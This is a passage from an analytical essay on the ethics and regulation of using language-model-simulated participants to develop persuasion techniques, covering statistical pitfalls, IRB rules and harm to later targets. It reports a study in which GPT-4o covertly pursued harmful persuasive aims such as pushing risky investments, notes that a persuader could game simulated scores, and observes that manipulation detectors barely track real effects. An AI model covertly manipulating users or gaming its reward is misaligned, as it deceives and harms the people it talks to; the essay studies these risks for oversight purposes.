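In a randomised trial, chance decides who sees which message. The two groups are alike on average, so any difference in their answers must come from the message. In a simulated experiment, the same persona can see both messages, but the model may imagine a different person each time. A description such as "a 30-year-old man" fits millions of people, and the model fills in the rest from the prompt, including the message. Lin and colleagues give the example of two AI health coaches, one of which talks about exercise in technical terms. The model may respond to that coach as a serious athlete and to the other as someone less active.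 If one simulated man is more satisfied than the other, the reason could be a better coach or a man who is easier to please.

A simulation could show an effect where none exists if the model plays a different mix of people after each message. Suppose conservatives support a policy 70% of the time and everyone else 30%, and neither of two messages changes anyone's mind. If the model plays a conservative in 60% of its runs after the first message and 40% after the second, average support will be 54% after the first and 46% after the second.

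Support after first message = 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

Support after second message = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The first message appears 8 points more persuasive, although it has persuaded nobody. A persuader trained on such scores could learn to change which person the model simulates instead of changing a person's mind.

Simulated participants who receive different messages may also differ in other ways. Observational studies have the same weakness, since people who read a certain newspaper may differ from other people before they open it. Researchers tested for this by asking simulated participants about things that no message could change, such as their race or citizenship, and about stable traits such as party affiliation. In a real trial, groups that received different messages would give much the same answers. In the simulations, the answers often differed between conditions,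 both in survey experiments and in conversations about books and films.

Adding traits to the persona reduced the problem for many of the models, but not all. Generic details such as income and education sometimes made it worse at first, while answers to questions closely related to the topic helped more. Because no list of traits is complete, Lin and colleagues recommend treating simulated experiments as observational by default. They also say the problem follows naturally from a model's skill at inferring context, so more capable models may still have it.

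### Two ways to validate a simulation

Researchers who want to rely on simulated results have two broad strategies, which Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation and statistical calibration.

Heuristic validation means showing that simulated and human results agree in one setting and then relying on the simulation in a related one. A team might use simulated personas to reproduce a published experiment on trust, then use the same personas for new questions about trust. This is reasonable for exploration, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will match in the new setting. The model may have memorised the published experiment. Its errors may also be related to what is being studied, in which case even small errors can greatly distort the results. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based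 on them was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 40% of the time.

Statistical calibration assumes that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. It needs a group of people whose real responses the researchers can compare with simulated ones. Suppose a campaign shows a message to 10,000 simulated voters, and their support rises by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale. It then recruits 200 real voters from the same population, whose support rises by 4 points. Simulated versions of those 200 people, given the same message, rise by 9 points. The simulation is 5 points too high where the campaign can check it, so the campaign takes 5 points off the large sample:

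10 − (9 − 4) = 5

This removes the bias but can add noise if the simulation predicts individuals badly. A method called prediction-powered inference therefore starts from the human result and uses the simulation only as far as it helps:

estimate = H − λ(S₁ − S₂)

Here H is the human average (4), S₁ is the simulated average for the same people (9), and S₂ is the average for the large simulated sample (10). The weight λ depends on how well the simulation predicts individual people. If λ is 1, the estimate is 5 again. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.5, and if λ is 0, the campaign ignores the simulation.

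The simulated voters add surprisingly little. With the best choice of λ, the 200 people and the simulation together are worth

n / (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

people, where n is the human sample, N the simulated one, and r the correlation between real and simulated responses. If r is 0.4, the 10,000 simulated voters raise the value of the sample from 200 people to about 237. If r is 0.2, close to the average for the digital twins of Peng and colleagues, they raise it to about 208. Practical results have been similar. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions.

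Calibration makes a simulated study trustworthy mainly by adding data from real people. The correction is valid only for the population and messages that the human sample represents. For example, a campaign that calibrates its simulation on 200 students and then targets pensioners has not corrected its results for pensioners.

### Predicting the effect of manipulation

Most of this evidence concerns surveys and openly presented messages. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied how 1,035 people in the United States and Britain responded to conversations in which an AI system had a hidden aim. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the belief again. In some conversations the assistant secretly pursued a harmful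 aim, such as promoting risky investments, and in others a beneficial one. In some conditions it also used the participant's personal profile.

The researchers then gave four language models the finished conversation and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief was between 0.38 and 0.46, and the average error was 14 to 17 points. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other, so predicting no change for everyone would also have given an average error of about 16 points. Only GPT-4o, with an error of 14.3, did clearly better than that. The predictions gave some indication of who would move and in which direction, but little indication of how far.

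The models also had an easier task than a simulated participant because they could read what the person had said. A simulated participant has to generate that side of the conversation. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores made little difference for most of the models.

GPT-4o's predictions correlated most strongly (0.54) when the assistant used personal details to pursue a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that beliefs are easier to predict when the strategy is more obvious. If so, simulation may work best for some of the influence that an ethics board would most want to stop. However, error size did not differ reliably between conditions for three of the four models, so this result needs repeating.

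The study also tested existing automated tools for detecting manipulation and related tactics. Their results were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, except for one general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.137. Wei and colleagues, who penalised their persuaders for misaligned strategies, also relied on an automated detector. Such a detector can show that a persuader uses fewer objectionable tactics, but a low count is weak evidence that the persuader has little effect on people.

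### Why low accuracy offers little protection

Simulated influence studies warrant an ethics board's concern even if their results are unreliable, because a simulation that is inaccurate on average can still help someone find a persuasive technique that works on real people.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 messages, of which 20 would work on people. In simulation, half of those 20 appear to work, but so do 10% of the other 980. That leaves 108 messages, 98 of which would fail on people. This is a poor scientific result, but the team can now find ten messages that work by testing 108 instead of 1,000. The 16 informative matches that Shao and colleagues found are a real example of useful predictions within unimpressive overall results. El and Zou's sales pitches are another. People only slightly preferred the trained model's versions, but even a small advantage would be useful in a large campaign.

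Heavily optimising a persuader against simulated listeners may make its techniques less likely to work on real people, since it can end up with a tactic like bare repetition, which won over one type of simulated listener. Tests of how well simulations predict human responses mostly use messages that researchers wrote for people, so they provide little evidence about this problem. A board should therefore expect many techniques to fail on real people, but it cannot tell in advance which ones.

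A board also cannot rely on the simulation to estimate the harm. Simulations usually exaggerate effects, but they can also make a message look much weaker than it is, as the Claude Sonnet 5.5 result shows. If twins are less accurate for poorer and less educated people, the estimates will also be worst for some of the people ethics boards try hardest to protect.

### Confirming that a technique works

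The team with 108 promising messages still has to test them on people to find out which ten work. Heuristic validation can sometimes use published human data, so a team that is satisfied with it may never recruit anyone. Statistical calibration needs human responses to the messages in question, which usually requires a new study if the technique is new.

At a university, testing the results on real people normally brings the ethics board back in, provided the test counts as research on human subjects. Shen and colleagues had a review board's approval for a study involving deception. They avoided extreme and illegal topics, obtained consent, and told participants about the hidden aims at the end. These measures protect the people in the test, but the board gets involved only after the search is over and the team has its shortlist.

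A company can also test a technique by using it on real customers. Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, describes a study of about 330,000 bank customers that compared the bank's usual messages with ones that digital twins had helped to personalise. Response rates rose for two kinds of financial offer. The comparison could not isolate the effect of the AI, but that matters much less to a bank that wants more replies than to a researcher. When a company tests messages this way, it learns whether the technique transfers to real people by trying it on the people it already wants to influence.

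## Who counts as the research subject

The Common Rule largely determines whether an American study goes to an ethics board. It applies to research that a participating federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Many universities also apply it to the rest of their research on people.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the rule for research that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. OHRP's training course *Lesson 2* sets out three questions to answer in order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. The rule requires full board review only for research that involves human subjects and fits no exemption. The university's ethics office usually makes the decision, and the university may have stricter policies.

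### What counts as research

HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the text of the rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". According to OHRP, publication does not determine whether an activity is research, since some research is never published and much published work does not meet the definition. The definition excludes journalism and certain public health, criminal justice and national security activities.

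A team training a chatbot could argue that it is building a tool and not seeking knowledge. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the health secretary's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) considered a similar argument about data collected to train or check an algorithm. The committee accepted the argument only for algorithms that nobody will apply beyond the original data. It compared building a tool for wider use to developing a diagnostic test, and thought both should have the same oversight. A persuader model intended for the public would seem to need that oversight too.

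SACHRP's recommendations were only advice, and the government ended the committee on 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. Most simulated influence studies at universities are plainly research, so oversight usually depends on whether they involve a human subject.

### What makes someone a human subject

Under the Common Rule, a living individual is a human subject if an investigator intervenes or interacts with them and studies the resulting information, or if the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them. The second condition can apply even if the investigator never meets the person.

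The words "living individual" exclude the dead. A digital twin of a pensioner who died last year is therefore outside the rule, however intimate the records used to build it, unless those records also contain private information about living relatives. The definition does not mention AI systems, but a language model with a persona is not a "living individual" in any ordinary sense.

The subject is the person the information is about, who may not be the person who provides it. In an OHRP example, a researcher asks mothers questions only about their newborn babies, so the babies are the subjects and the mothers are not. By the same reasoning, if a researcher built a simulated twin of an elderly man from his daughter's account of how he handles money, the man would be the subject.

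SACHRP considered a harder case, in which a researcher collects pictures of people's faces from websites to study faces in general rather than those individuals. The committee did not think the drafters meant ethics offices to draw this distinction, and said that doing so would complicate the offices' decisions for little gain. In an earlier version of the advice, which HHS also published, the committee said more simply that people whose identifiable private information goes into AI research should count as human subjects. On this view, someone whose private records helped to train a simulator could be a subject even if nobody ever simulated that person.

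Interaction means communication or personal contact between investigator and subject. Intervention includes manipulating the subject or the subject's surroundings for research purposes, and OHRP gives the example of changing the background noise to study stress. Showing a volunteer a persuasive message qualifies, but showing it to a language model does not, because the model is not a living individual.

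The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the same definition of intervention in March 2026. More NIH-funded studies now have to register and report their results, according to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026). This is unlikely to affect studies that use only simulated participants, because the Common Rule's definition of a clinical trial requires at least one human subject.

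The remaining criterion is identifiable private information. Information is private if people reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. OHRP treats identifiability as a judgement about the circumstances and has no fixed list of identifying details.

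The revision that took effect in 2018 added the word "generates" to the definition. SACHRP interpreted this as a response to the fact that combining datasets can identify people whom no single dataset identifies. The rule does not settle whether a digital twin's prediction about a person counts as information about that person, a question the drafters probably did not consider. Suppose a twin built from a man's public posts predicts that he would hide a financial loss from his wife. The prediction is about an identified person and a private matter, but it may well be false, as the weak results for twins in the study by Peng and colleagues suggest.

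SACHRP took up a related question in October 2022, when it asked whether AI and large datasets let researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them free of regulation, with no meaningful difference from studying identifiable people. The committee was worried about the privacy of people whose sensitive details a model could reconstruct without their names, and did not discuss people on whom the findings might later be used. It recommended that the health secretary consider whether identifiability was still a useful limit on protection, and called a promised review of the concept overdue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) still lists identifiability as an open issue, along with whether the rule adequately protects people whose private information is used to develop AI.

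### Exemptions

The rule exempts eight categories of research on human subjects from full review. The most relevant to influence studies are surveys and interviews, benign behavioural interventions, and reuse of existing data.

Surveys and interviews with adults are exempt if the researchers do not record who the participants are, or if disclosing the answers could not reasonably damage them. Otherwise they can be exempt after a limited review, which covers only privacy and confidentiality. After only a limited review, an ethics office might therefore let a team interview pensioners for two hours each and build digital twins from the transcripts. This is an inference that assumes the office treats the simulation as a way of analysing the interviews. A cautious office could decide that simulating named people goes well beyond an interview study.

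A benign behavioural intervention is a brief task or experience, such as playing an online game or dividing a small sum of money with someone else. It must be harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that it will offend or embarrass anyone. The participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the researchers may collect only spoken or written answers or recordings. The conditions on recording identities and disclosing answers are the same as for surveys.

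The rule does not define "brief", but the University of Oregon (2024) reads it as a few minutes to a few hours in total. According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), the exemption is for research where board review would probably add little protection.

When researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of a study, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed to this beforehand. They need not know what the deception is, but they must know that the researchers will mislead them or keep them unaware. Guidance from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2019) gives the example of a study of tipping policies, which qualifies because the participants know it involves deception and agree to take part. A study that hides a chatbot's persuasive aim until the end does not qualify unless the researchers warn participants about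 deception at the start. This warning may make participants more suspicious, which is a problem for research on how unsuspecting people respond.

Reuse of existing identifiable data is exempt if the data are publicly available, or if the researchers record the data in a form that does not readily reveal identities, do not contact the people concerned and do not re-identify them. Other exemptions cover some health data already protected by privacy law, and data from people who gave broad consent to future research. SACHRP thought the exemptions for public and de-identified data could cover much AI research, and described much of this research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

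### One chatbot developed in five ways

Suppose a university team with federal funding trains a chatbot to persuade pensioners to move their savings from bank deposits into an investment fund, rewarding it whenever a simulated pensioner agrees. The rule does not discuss simulated participants, so the results below are inferences from its text, some much safer than others.

| How the team develops the chatbot | Likely result | How firm the inference is |
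|---|---|---|
| With invented personas | No review | Very firm, because there is no living individual |
| With personas drawn from anonymous survey data | No review | Firm, because the rule excludes non-identifiable data |
| With digital twins of named pensioners | Review, unless an exemption applies | Firm for private records, less so for public posts |
| In simulation, then with consenting volunteers | Review of the human test, unless it is exempt | Firm that the volunteers are subjects; the exemption depends on the design |
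| In simulation, then by launching a product | Probably no review at any stage | Moderate, because it depends on who studies the customers and why |

The Common Rule does not require a team to consult a review board to train a chatbot on conversations with invented personas, even if there are a million conversations. Whether there is a human subject does not depend on the size of the simulation, the tactics the chatbot learns or the team's plans for it.

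Using real survey data changes little if the team cannot identify the respondents. If the team starts with names and removes them, the research is probably exempt, as long as nobody tries to re-identify or contact the respondents. If the team conducts the survey itself, the respondents are human subjects, though an ordinary survey is often exempt. Universities can be stricter. The University of Washington, for example, has broadened its interpretation of "human subject" to cover some AI research on de-identified data because of the risk of re-identification.

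The digital twins are based on living people whom the team can identify, so using these people's private financial records makes them human subjects. Even so, the team may not need their consent. SACHRP expected boards to classify most AI research on existing identifiable data as minimal risk, meaning no riskier than daily life or a routine examination, and to waive consent because asking everyone would be impracticable.

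A board could reasonably treat the savings chatbot differently, because practising on someone's simulated twin to learn how to persuade that person to move their money is more intrusive than looking for patterns in old records. If the team also plans to use the chatbot on the same pensioners it modelled, the board can consider the effect on them as an effect on research subjects.

When a study involves volunteers only after the simulation, the board's role begins with the volunteers. A separate section of the rule covers research that starts with no plan to involve human subjects. If the researchers later decide to involve them, the board must first approve that part of the work, unless it is exempt.

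A ten-minute chatbot conversation about imaginary savings could be exempt as a benign intervention if participants are warned that the chatbot may mislead them. A test in which volunteers move their own money could not easily qualify, because a bad decision might affect them for years. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* advises reviewers to look for vulnerabilities that affect people's ability to agree in advance. Dementia could be such a vulnerability, but being a pensioner is not one in itself.

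If the university team instead gives the chatbot to a bank, and the bank just offers it to customers, the launch is not research and the customers are not human subjects. That could change if the team randomly assigned customers to different versions and studied their choices. A bank that ran the same comparison itself, without federal funding, would normally fall outside the Common Rule.

A team has to go through an ethics process to try the chatbot on 100 volunteers who know they are in a study and can leave, but a bank can use it on 100,000 customers who know nothing about the research without any board having to consider them. This gives a team that wants to avoid delay a perverse incentive to skip the test on volunteers, which is the more careful step.

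### What triggers review elsewhere

Canada's main policy for publicly funded research, the Tri-Council Policy Statement (2022 edition), requires review of research involving living human participants. It defines participants as people whose data, or whose responses to a researcher's questions or stimuli, help to answer the research question. This definition covers digital twins of named people but not invented personas. Research that relies only on existing anonymous information needs no review, as long as it does not produce identifiable information. This is close to the American position, although Canada does not have the same exemption for benign interventions.

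Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research (2023 edition) is worded more broadly. It covers research "with or about people, or their data or tissue". A study of how to persuade pensioners is arguably about people even if every pensioner in it is simulated. But the statement then describes participation in terms of real people and their information, so a committee would have to read it loosely to claim oversight of a study that involves neither.

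The United Kingdom has no general law requiring ethics review of all research on people. Specific laws cover areas such as drug trials, health service bodies have their own review system, and universities and funders set most of the rules for behavioural research. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, defined human participants in its 2015 framework to include human data and records as well as living people. That definition would include digital twins but not invented personas.

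The European Union also leaves most ethics review of behavioural research to its member states, but it sets conditions for the projects it funds. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment. The 2021 guidance has separate sections on human participants, personal data and AI, so a project can face ethical scrutiny for developing an AI system even if no people take part. Of the four, this is the clearest route to reviewing a purely simulated influence study, though it applies only to projects that seek EU money.

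### The person modelled

The people whose lives and words go into a simulation have the best claim to count as its subjects, because they are real and researchers are using material that came from them. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own studies with a language model in place of the participant. These researchers were surprised at first by how familiar the answers sounded, but came to see several ethical problems.

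The model that simulated participants rarely challenged researchers and tended to accept the premises of their questions. Real participants sometimes did not. One researcher who studied delivery and ride-hailing workers had assumed that the apps told drivers too little, and some drivers contradicted her. Another researcher recalled a worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive practice but did not want to discuss it. A simulated worker might reveal the kind of thing that this worker chose to keep private. Kapania and colleagues also warn that a model trained on online forums could show workers' tactics for resisting their employers to people the workers never meant to tell.

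They argue that researchers should extend their concern for consent to everyone whose data helped to produce the model. This is easiest for digital twins, since there is a particular person to ask. It is much harder for an invented pensioner, whose answers may depend a little on each of millions of people. Researchers could not ask them all before each simulation, so developers would have to get their consent when collecting the training data, long before an ethics board hears of the study. The interviews are evidence of what researchers think, and the people whose data trained the models might see things differently.

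Data protection law gives people who are modelled some rights, whether or not they count as human subjects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identified or identifiable living people, and it generally applies to companies as well as universities. Anyone building a twin of a named person needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and must respect limits on its use. The regulation makes allowances for scientific research and does not cover truly anonymous data. In the United States, the federal health privacy rule generally requires a patient's authorisation for research on their records, but a board can waive this requirement.

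Ethicists have begun to write standards for simulations of real people. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that weighs harm and proportionality, supported by values that include transparency and permission to use the information. The weight of each value would vary with the setting, so a duplicate for medical decisions and one for entertainment need not meet the same standards. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm had earlier proposed five conditions, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*: consent, some positive value, transparency, steps to reduce harm, and respect for the context.

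These proposals fit influence research only partly. Danaher and Nyholm's transparency condition, for example, is meant to ensure that people know when they are talking to a duplicate instead of the real person. But an influence study tests persuasion on the duplicate, and the public may never interact with it. Consent still matters, because a pensioner might happily share her records for a study of financial planning but refuse to let anyone use them to practise selling her an investment. Even if she agrees, her consent cannot cover the other pensioners on whom the bank later uses the chatbot.

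### The simulated participant

Some experiments would be cruel if the simulated participants could suffer. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants were severely stressed. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. Aher and colleagues knew of no law or ethics board policy against mistreating simulated agents.

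The argument for protecting simulated participants starts from the idea that suffering matters whoever or whatever experiences it. Research ethics already extends beyond humans, since separate committees review experiments on animals. If there is a real chance that some AI systems have experiences, a project that runs millions of distressing conversations could do great harm, and avoiding needless cruelty would take little effort.

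The argument against counting simulated participants as research subjects is that language models learn from human writing and can produce convincing expressions of distress without feeling any. It is also unclear who would be harmed, since a thousand personas may be one model playing a thousand roles, much as an actor does not become a new person for each part. Neither side can currently prove its case, but researchers can still avoid gratuitous cruelty.

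Aher and colleagues note that unpleasant simulations may also harm the people who write and read them, and that perhaps some should never be run. That is a good reason for care, but it does not protect the people who receive the finished messages. A team could treat its simulated pensioners well and still produce a chatbot that defrauds real pensioners of their savings.

### The later target

The people a chatbot later targets are living individuals, but they meet no other part of the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. During the simulation, no investigator contacts them, changes their surroundings or holds private information about them. The researchers may not know who they will be. When the chatbot reaches them, the person using it is usually selling or campaigning rather than doing research.

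SACHRP recognised this kind of gap. It noted that much AI research would not count as involving human subjects, and it listed ethical concerns for people who are not subjects, such as profiling and harm to whole groups. It referred readers to its separate advice on protecting non-subjects from research harm, which *Recommendations for IRB Review* dates to March 2022. It also wrote that boards have little "wiggle room" in deciding whether the rule applies.

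One response would be to count the people a technique is later used on as research subjects. The results of an ordinary study may have some distant effect on people outside it, but the sole purpose of the technique in the savings study is to change the behaviour of real pensioners, and the simulated ones only stand in for them. It seems strange for the ethics review to leave out the people the research most directly targets.

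The term "research subject" would become unworkable if it included everyone on whom an influence technique might later be used. Almost any applied research eventually affects other people, and nobody could get consent from all of them or give them a chance to withdraw. The existing definition covers people whom investigators use to gain knowledge, and those people need protections that make sense during a study. Later targets need a different kind of protection, which is for somebody to examine the technique before anyone uses it on them.

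The Common Rule allows the head of a federal department to require activities that the department funds or regulates to follow some or all of the rule, even if the rule would not otherwise cover them. A funder could therefore send simulated influence studies to ethics boards without redefining a human subject. But the boards' criteria were written for participants, so they would have to work out how much of their authority extends to people who are not participants.

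## Whether a board may weigh harm to people outside the study

Suppose the savings chatbot does reach a board. The university team now wants to test it on 100 volunteers, who will move their own money. The board can insist on a clearer consent form, a limit on the sums and a full explanation afterwards. Whether it can also consider harm to the pensioners who will use the chatbot at a bank next year depends mainly on one sentence of the Common Rule.

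### The clause on long-range effects

Section 46.111(a)(2) contains the main risk test for a study. Under the current eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The only example given of such effects is the effect of research on public policy.

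The National Commission (1978) proposed this exclusion in its recommendations on ethics boards, a few months before it published the Belmont Report. It wanted to separate the effects of a study from everything else that might happen to the subjects, such as the side effects of a treatment they would receive anyway. It also said the board should not be responsible for the long-range effects of applying the results. But the commission thought these effects could matter to a university deciding whether to allow the research, and that the board could advise the university about them.

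An early US Public Health Service policy, which the National Academies quote, listed "the protection of the subject from misuse of the findings" as a concern in low-risk social research. That wording covers harm to the subject but does not mention people outside the study.

HHS (1981) adopted the commission's exclusion when it rewrote its regulations. A few of the roughly 500 commenters on the draft found the exclusion unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few others supported it. The department kept it and explained that boards should consider the risks of conducting the research, not its possible long-range effects on public policy.

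Neither the commission's comment on the clause nor the department's reply to the critics contains an argument for it. According to *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024), the clause's stated purpose is to prevent possible long-range risks from blocking beneficial research. The paper also suggests another reading, that the drafters did not want large benefits to society to outweigh harm to participants. That reading would fit the history of research scandals, but the clause excludes only long-range risks, and the importance of the knowledge still counts in the study's favour.

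So the board may credit the savings study with useful knowledge about how older people make financial decisions, but may not count the harm someone could do with that knowledge. It could try to correct for this by deciding that knowing how to mislead pensioners is unimportant, but the commission advised boards not to stop a study of marginal scientific importance if it presents no significant risk to subjects. A team that does more of its work in simulation needs fewer volunteers, so its study passes more easily.

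A board that wanted to consider the bank's customers could argue that the clause does not cover them. The rule does not define "long-range", a launch next month is not distant, and selling investments is not public policy. The team would also be handing over a working chatbot, not just knowledge. The opposing argument is that using a technique a study produced is applying its results, in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

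The board has a safer option under section 46.112, which lets university officials refuse a study the board has approved, but not approve one it has refused. The board could approve the test on volunteers and warn the officials about possible harm to the bank's customers, much as the commission suggested in 1978. The officials could then consider the long-range effects, though no rule requires them to.

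### What other countries allow

Rothstein and colleagues asked scholars of research ethics and law in 22 countries whether ethics boards there are required, allowed or forbidden to consider the wider effects of a study.

| Effects of the research | Boards must consider them | Boards may consider them | Boards may not consider them |
|---|---|---|---|
| On society, such as health equity | 8 countries | 13 countries | United States |
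| After the research period | 3 countries | 18 countries | United States |

The eight countries that require boards to consider societal effects are Canada, China, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Of the 13 that permit it, only three do so explicitly. For the other ten, Rothstein and colleagues inferred permission from broad wording and the lack of any ban. Boards in Israel, the Netherlands and Qatar commonly use this freedom, while boards in France do not.

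The survey relied on one or a few experts per country, and others might read the same laws differently. In most of the countries, it is generally unknown how often boards consider these effects or whether doing so changes any research. The survey is therefore good evidence that the American ban is unusual, but not that boards elsewhere protect the public better.

It also covered only biomedical research, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that sells investments. Canada's requirement probably does apply, because the country's national policy includes the social sciences. Britain's may not, because separate rules cover behavioural research there.

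### Advice on protecting non-subjects

A study can put people outside it at risk long before anyone applies its results. For example, a volunteer in a vaccine trial might infect a relative. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) concerns people like this relative, who face risks from research but do not meet the definition of a human subject.

The Common Rule's approval criteria mention only risks to subjects. But institutions must also report unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others", and the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) found that nothing in the regulations specifically prohibits boards from reviewing risks to non-subjects. SACHRP also cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men's syphilis untreated. Starting in 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren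 who had probably caught the disease as a result.

SACHRP recommended that boards identify and try to minimise risks to non-subjects, especially people who do not know they are at risk and cannot protect themselves. It limited this to risks that are more than minimal, meaning greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. It also recommended that boards consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research ("causal proximity").

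The bank's customers fit part of this description well, since they will not know about the research and may have little defence against a chatbot trained to persuade them. The threshold is harder to meet. Losing one's savings is serious, but the bank could argue that dealing with a persuasive salesman is an ordinary risk of daily life. A political message that influences a million voters would be even less likely to meet the threshold, because it shifts each voter only slightly.

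Causal proximity would probably exclude the customers anyway. SACHRP gave the example of a study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders. A board could consider the stigma that the results might bring to these families, but not possible government surveillance in response, because that depends on later decisions. A bank's decision to use a chatbot seems to be the same sort of later decision. SACHRP considered the clause on long-range effects a useful limit and did not recommend that boards go beyond it.

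Oddly, if the savings study found that lonely pensioners were especially easy to persuade, a board following the advice could consider the stigma that publishing this might cause, but probably not the money those pensioners would lose when somebody acted on the finding.

SACHRP also acknowledged that research on non-identifiable data can harm groups even though it needs no board review. It left it to sponsors, institutions, investigators, journal editors and others to prevent such harm. Studies with invented personas can likewise harm groups without needing board review. SACHRP's advice was never binding, so even a study that reaches a board may not receive the wider review it recommended.

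### How boards treat social risks

Some boards depart from the text of the rule. Klitzman (2013), in *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*, interviewed leaders of 34 American boards and 12 other members and administrators. Boards differed in whether they considered social risks, how much weight they gave them, and how they balanced them against risks and benefits to individuals. SACHRP also observed that many boards routinely consider risks to non-subjects.

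Some of this is consistent with the rule. Klitzman points out that a risk to a group is also an indirect risk to its members, some of whom may be subjects in the study. A board could therefore consider how a finding about gullible pensioners would affect the 100 volunteers, who are pensioners themselves. But the interviews suggest that two universities could treat the same savings study quite differently, and that a researcher could not easily predict which approach a board would take.

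### Sparing participants or moving the harm

Even if boards had full authority over later harm, they would still have to decide whether simulation increases or reduces it. Supporters of simulation can appeal to the accepted principle that researchers should replace animals with other methods, such as cell cultures or computer models, where possible. If researchers can learn from a simulated pensioner that a sales pitch is misleading, it seems wrong to mislead a real one to find out.

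The American rules support this argument. Researchers must not expose subjects to unnecessary risk, and the National Commission thought a board could reject a study if an alternative offered the same likelihood of benefit with less risk. For now, simulated participants rarely meet that condition because their results do not transfer reliably to people. Researchers can still use them to test early drafts of a message, so that volunteers do not have to see what may be the worst versions.

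The comparison with animal research is weaker for the people who receive the finished product. A drug company that uses fewer animals must still test its drug on people and satisfy a regulator before selling it, so patients keep most of their protection. Influence techniques generally have no such regulator, and a human study may be the only time anyone outside the team examines them.

*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) argues that simulation increases the danger to the public because silicon subjects make manipulation more effective and much cheaper to develop. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on their simulations and warned that such tools could help people target groups with misinformation, manipulation and fraud. In another project, a language model labelled 935 political advertisements for $18.46, compared with $565.20 for the original human labelling.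 The model replaced the people who classify advertisements rather than the people the advertisements target, but the saving shows why the method is attractive. Chaudhary and Penn add that high error rates do not remove the concern, because people can use cheap methods on a large scale.

Cost and delay are poor safeguards, however. They hinder a message that helps people quit smoking as much as one that defrauds them, and they do little to stop a rich company that can already test messages on its customers. A lack of consent isn't enough to condemn a technique either, because nobody consents to each advertisement they see, and that alone doesn't make most advertisements unethical. An objection to a technique has to be about how it works or what it does to people.

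Human studies offer one protection unrelated to their cost. Volunteers can become upset, complain or lose money, researchers must report serious unexpected problems, and a board can then suspend the study. A simulated pensioner may produce a complaint, but it cannot lose savings, and no rule requires anyone to report the complaint.

The effect of simulation on later targets also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a human study would involve 500 volunteers, and the chatbot would lead 1% of them, or five people, into a bad investment. A bank would then use the chatbot on 100,000 customers and harm 1,000 of them. If the team would have developed the chatbot anyway through the human study, simulation spares the five volunteers, and the 1,000 customers are harmed either way. If the team could not have afforded the human study, the chatbot would not have been developed without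 simulation, so simulation adds 1,000 harmed customers and spares no volunteers.

Let p be the probability that the team would have developed the chatbot through the human study. Simulation reduces the expected number of people harmed only if

1,000 < p × 1,005

which means that p must be above about 99.5%. The numbers are invented, but later audiences are often so much larger than studies that even a small chance of enabling a harmful technique can outweigh the benefit to volunteers. For a chatbot that helps people quit smoking, the same calculation favours simulation, because cheaper development means that more people benefit.

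Both sides are therefore right about some studies, and deciding which side is right about a given study requires judging its effect on later targets. American boards are supposed to avoid that judgement. Kimmelman, writing about clinical research, gives a reason for making it somewhere in the system. Research exists to produce socially useful knowledge, so concerns about it extend beyond the welfare of participants.

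### The debate on group harms

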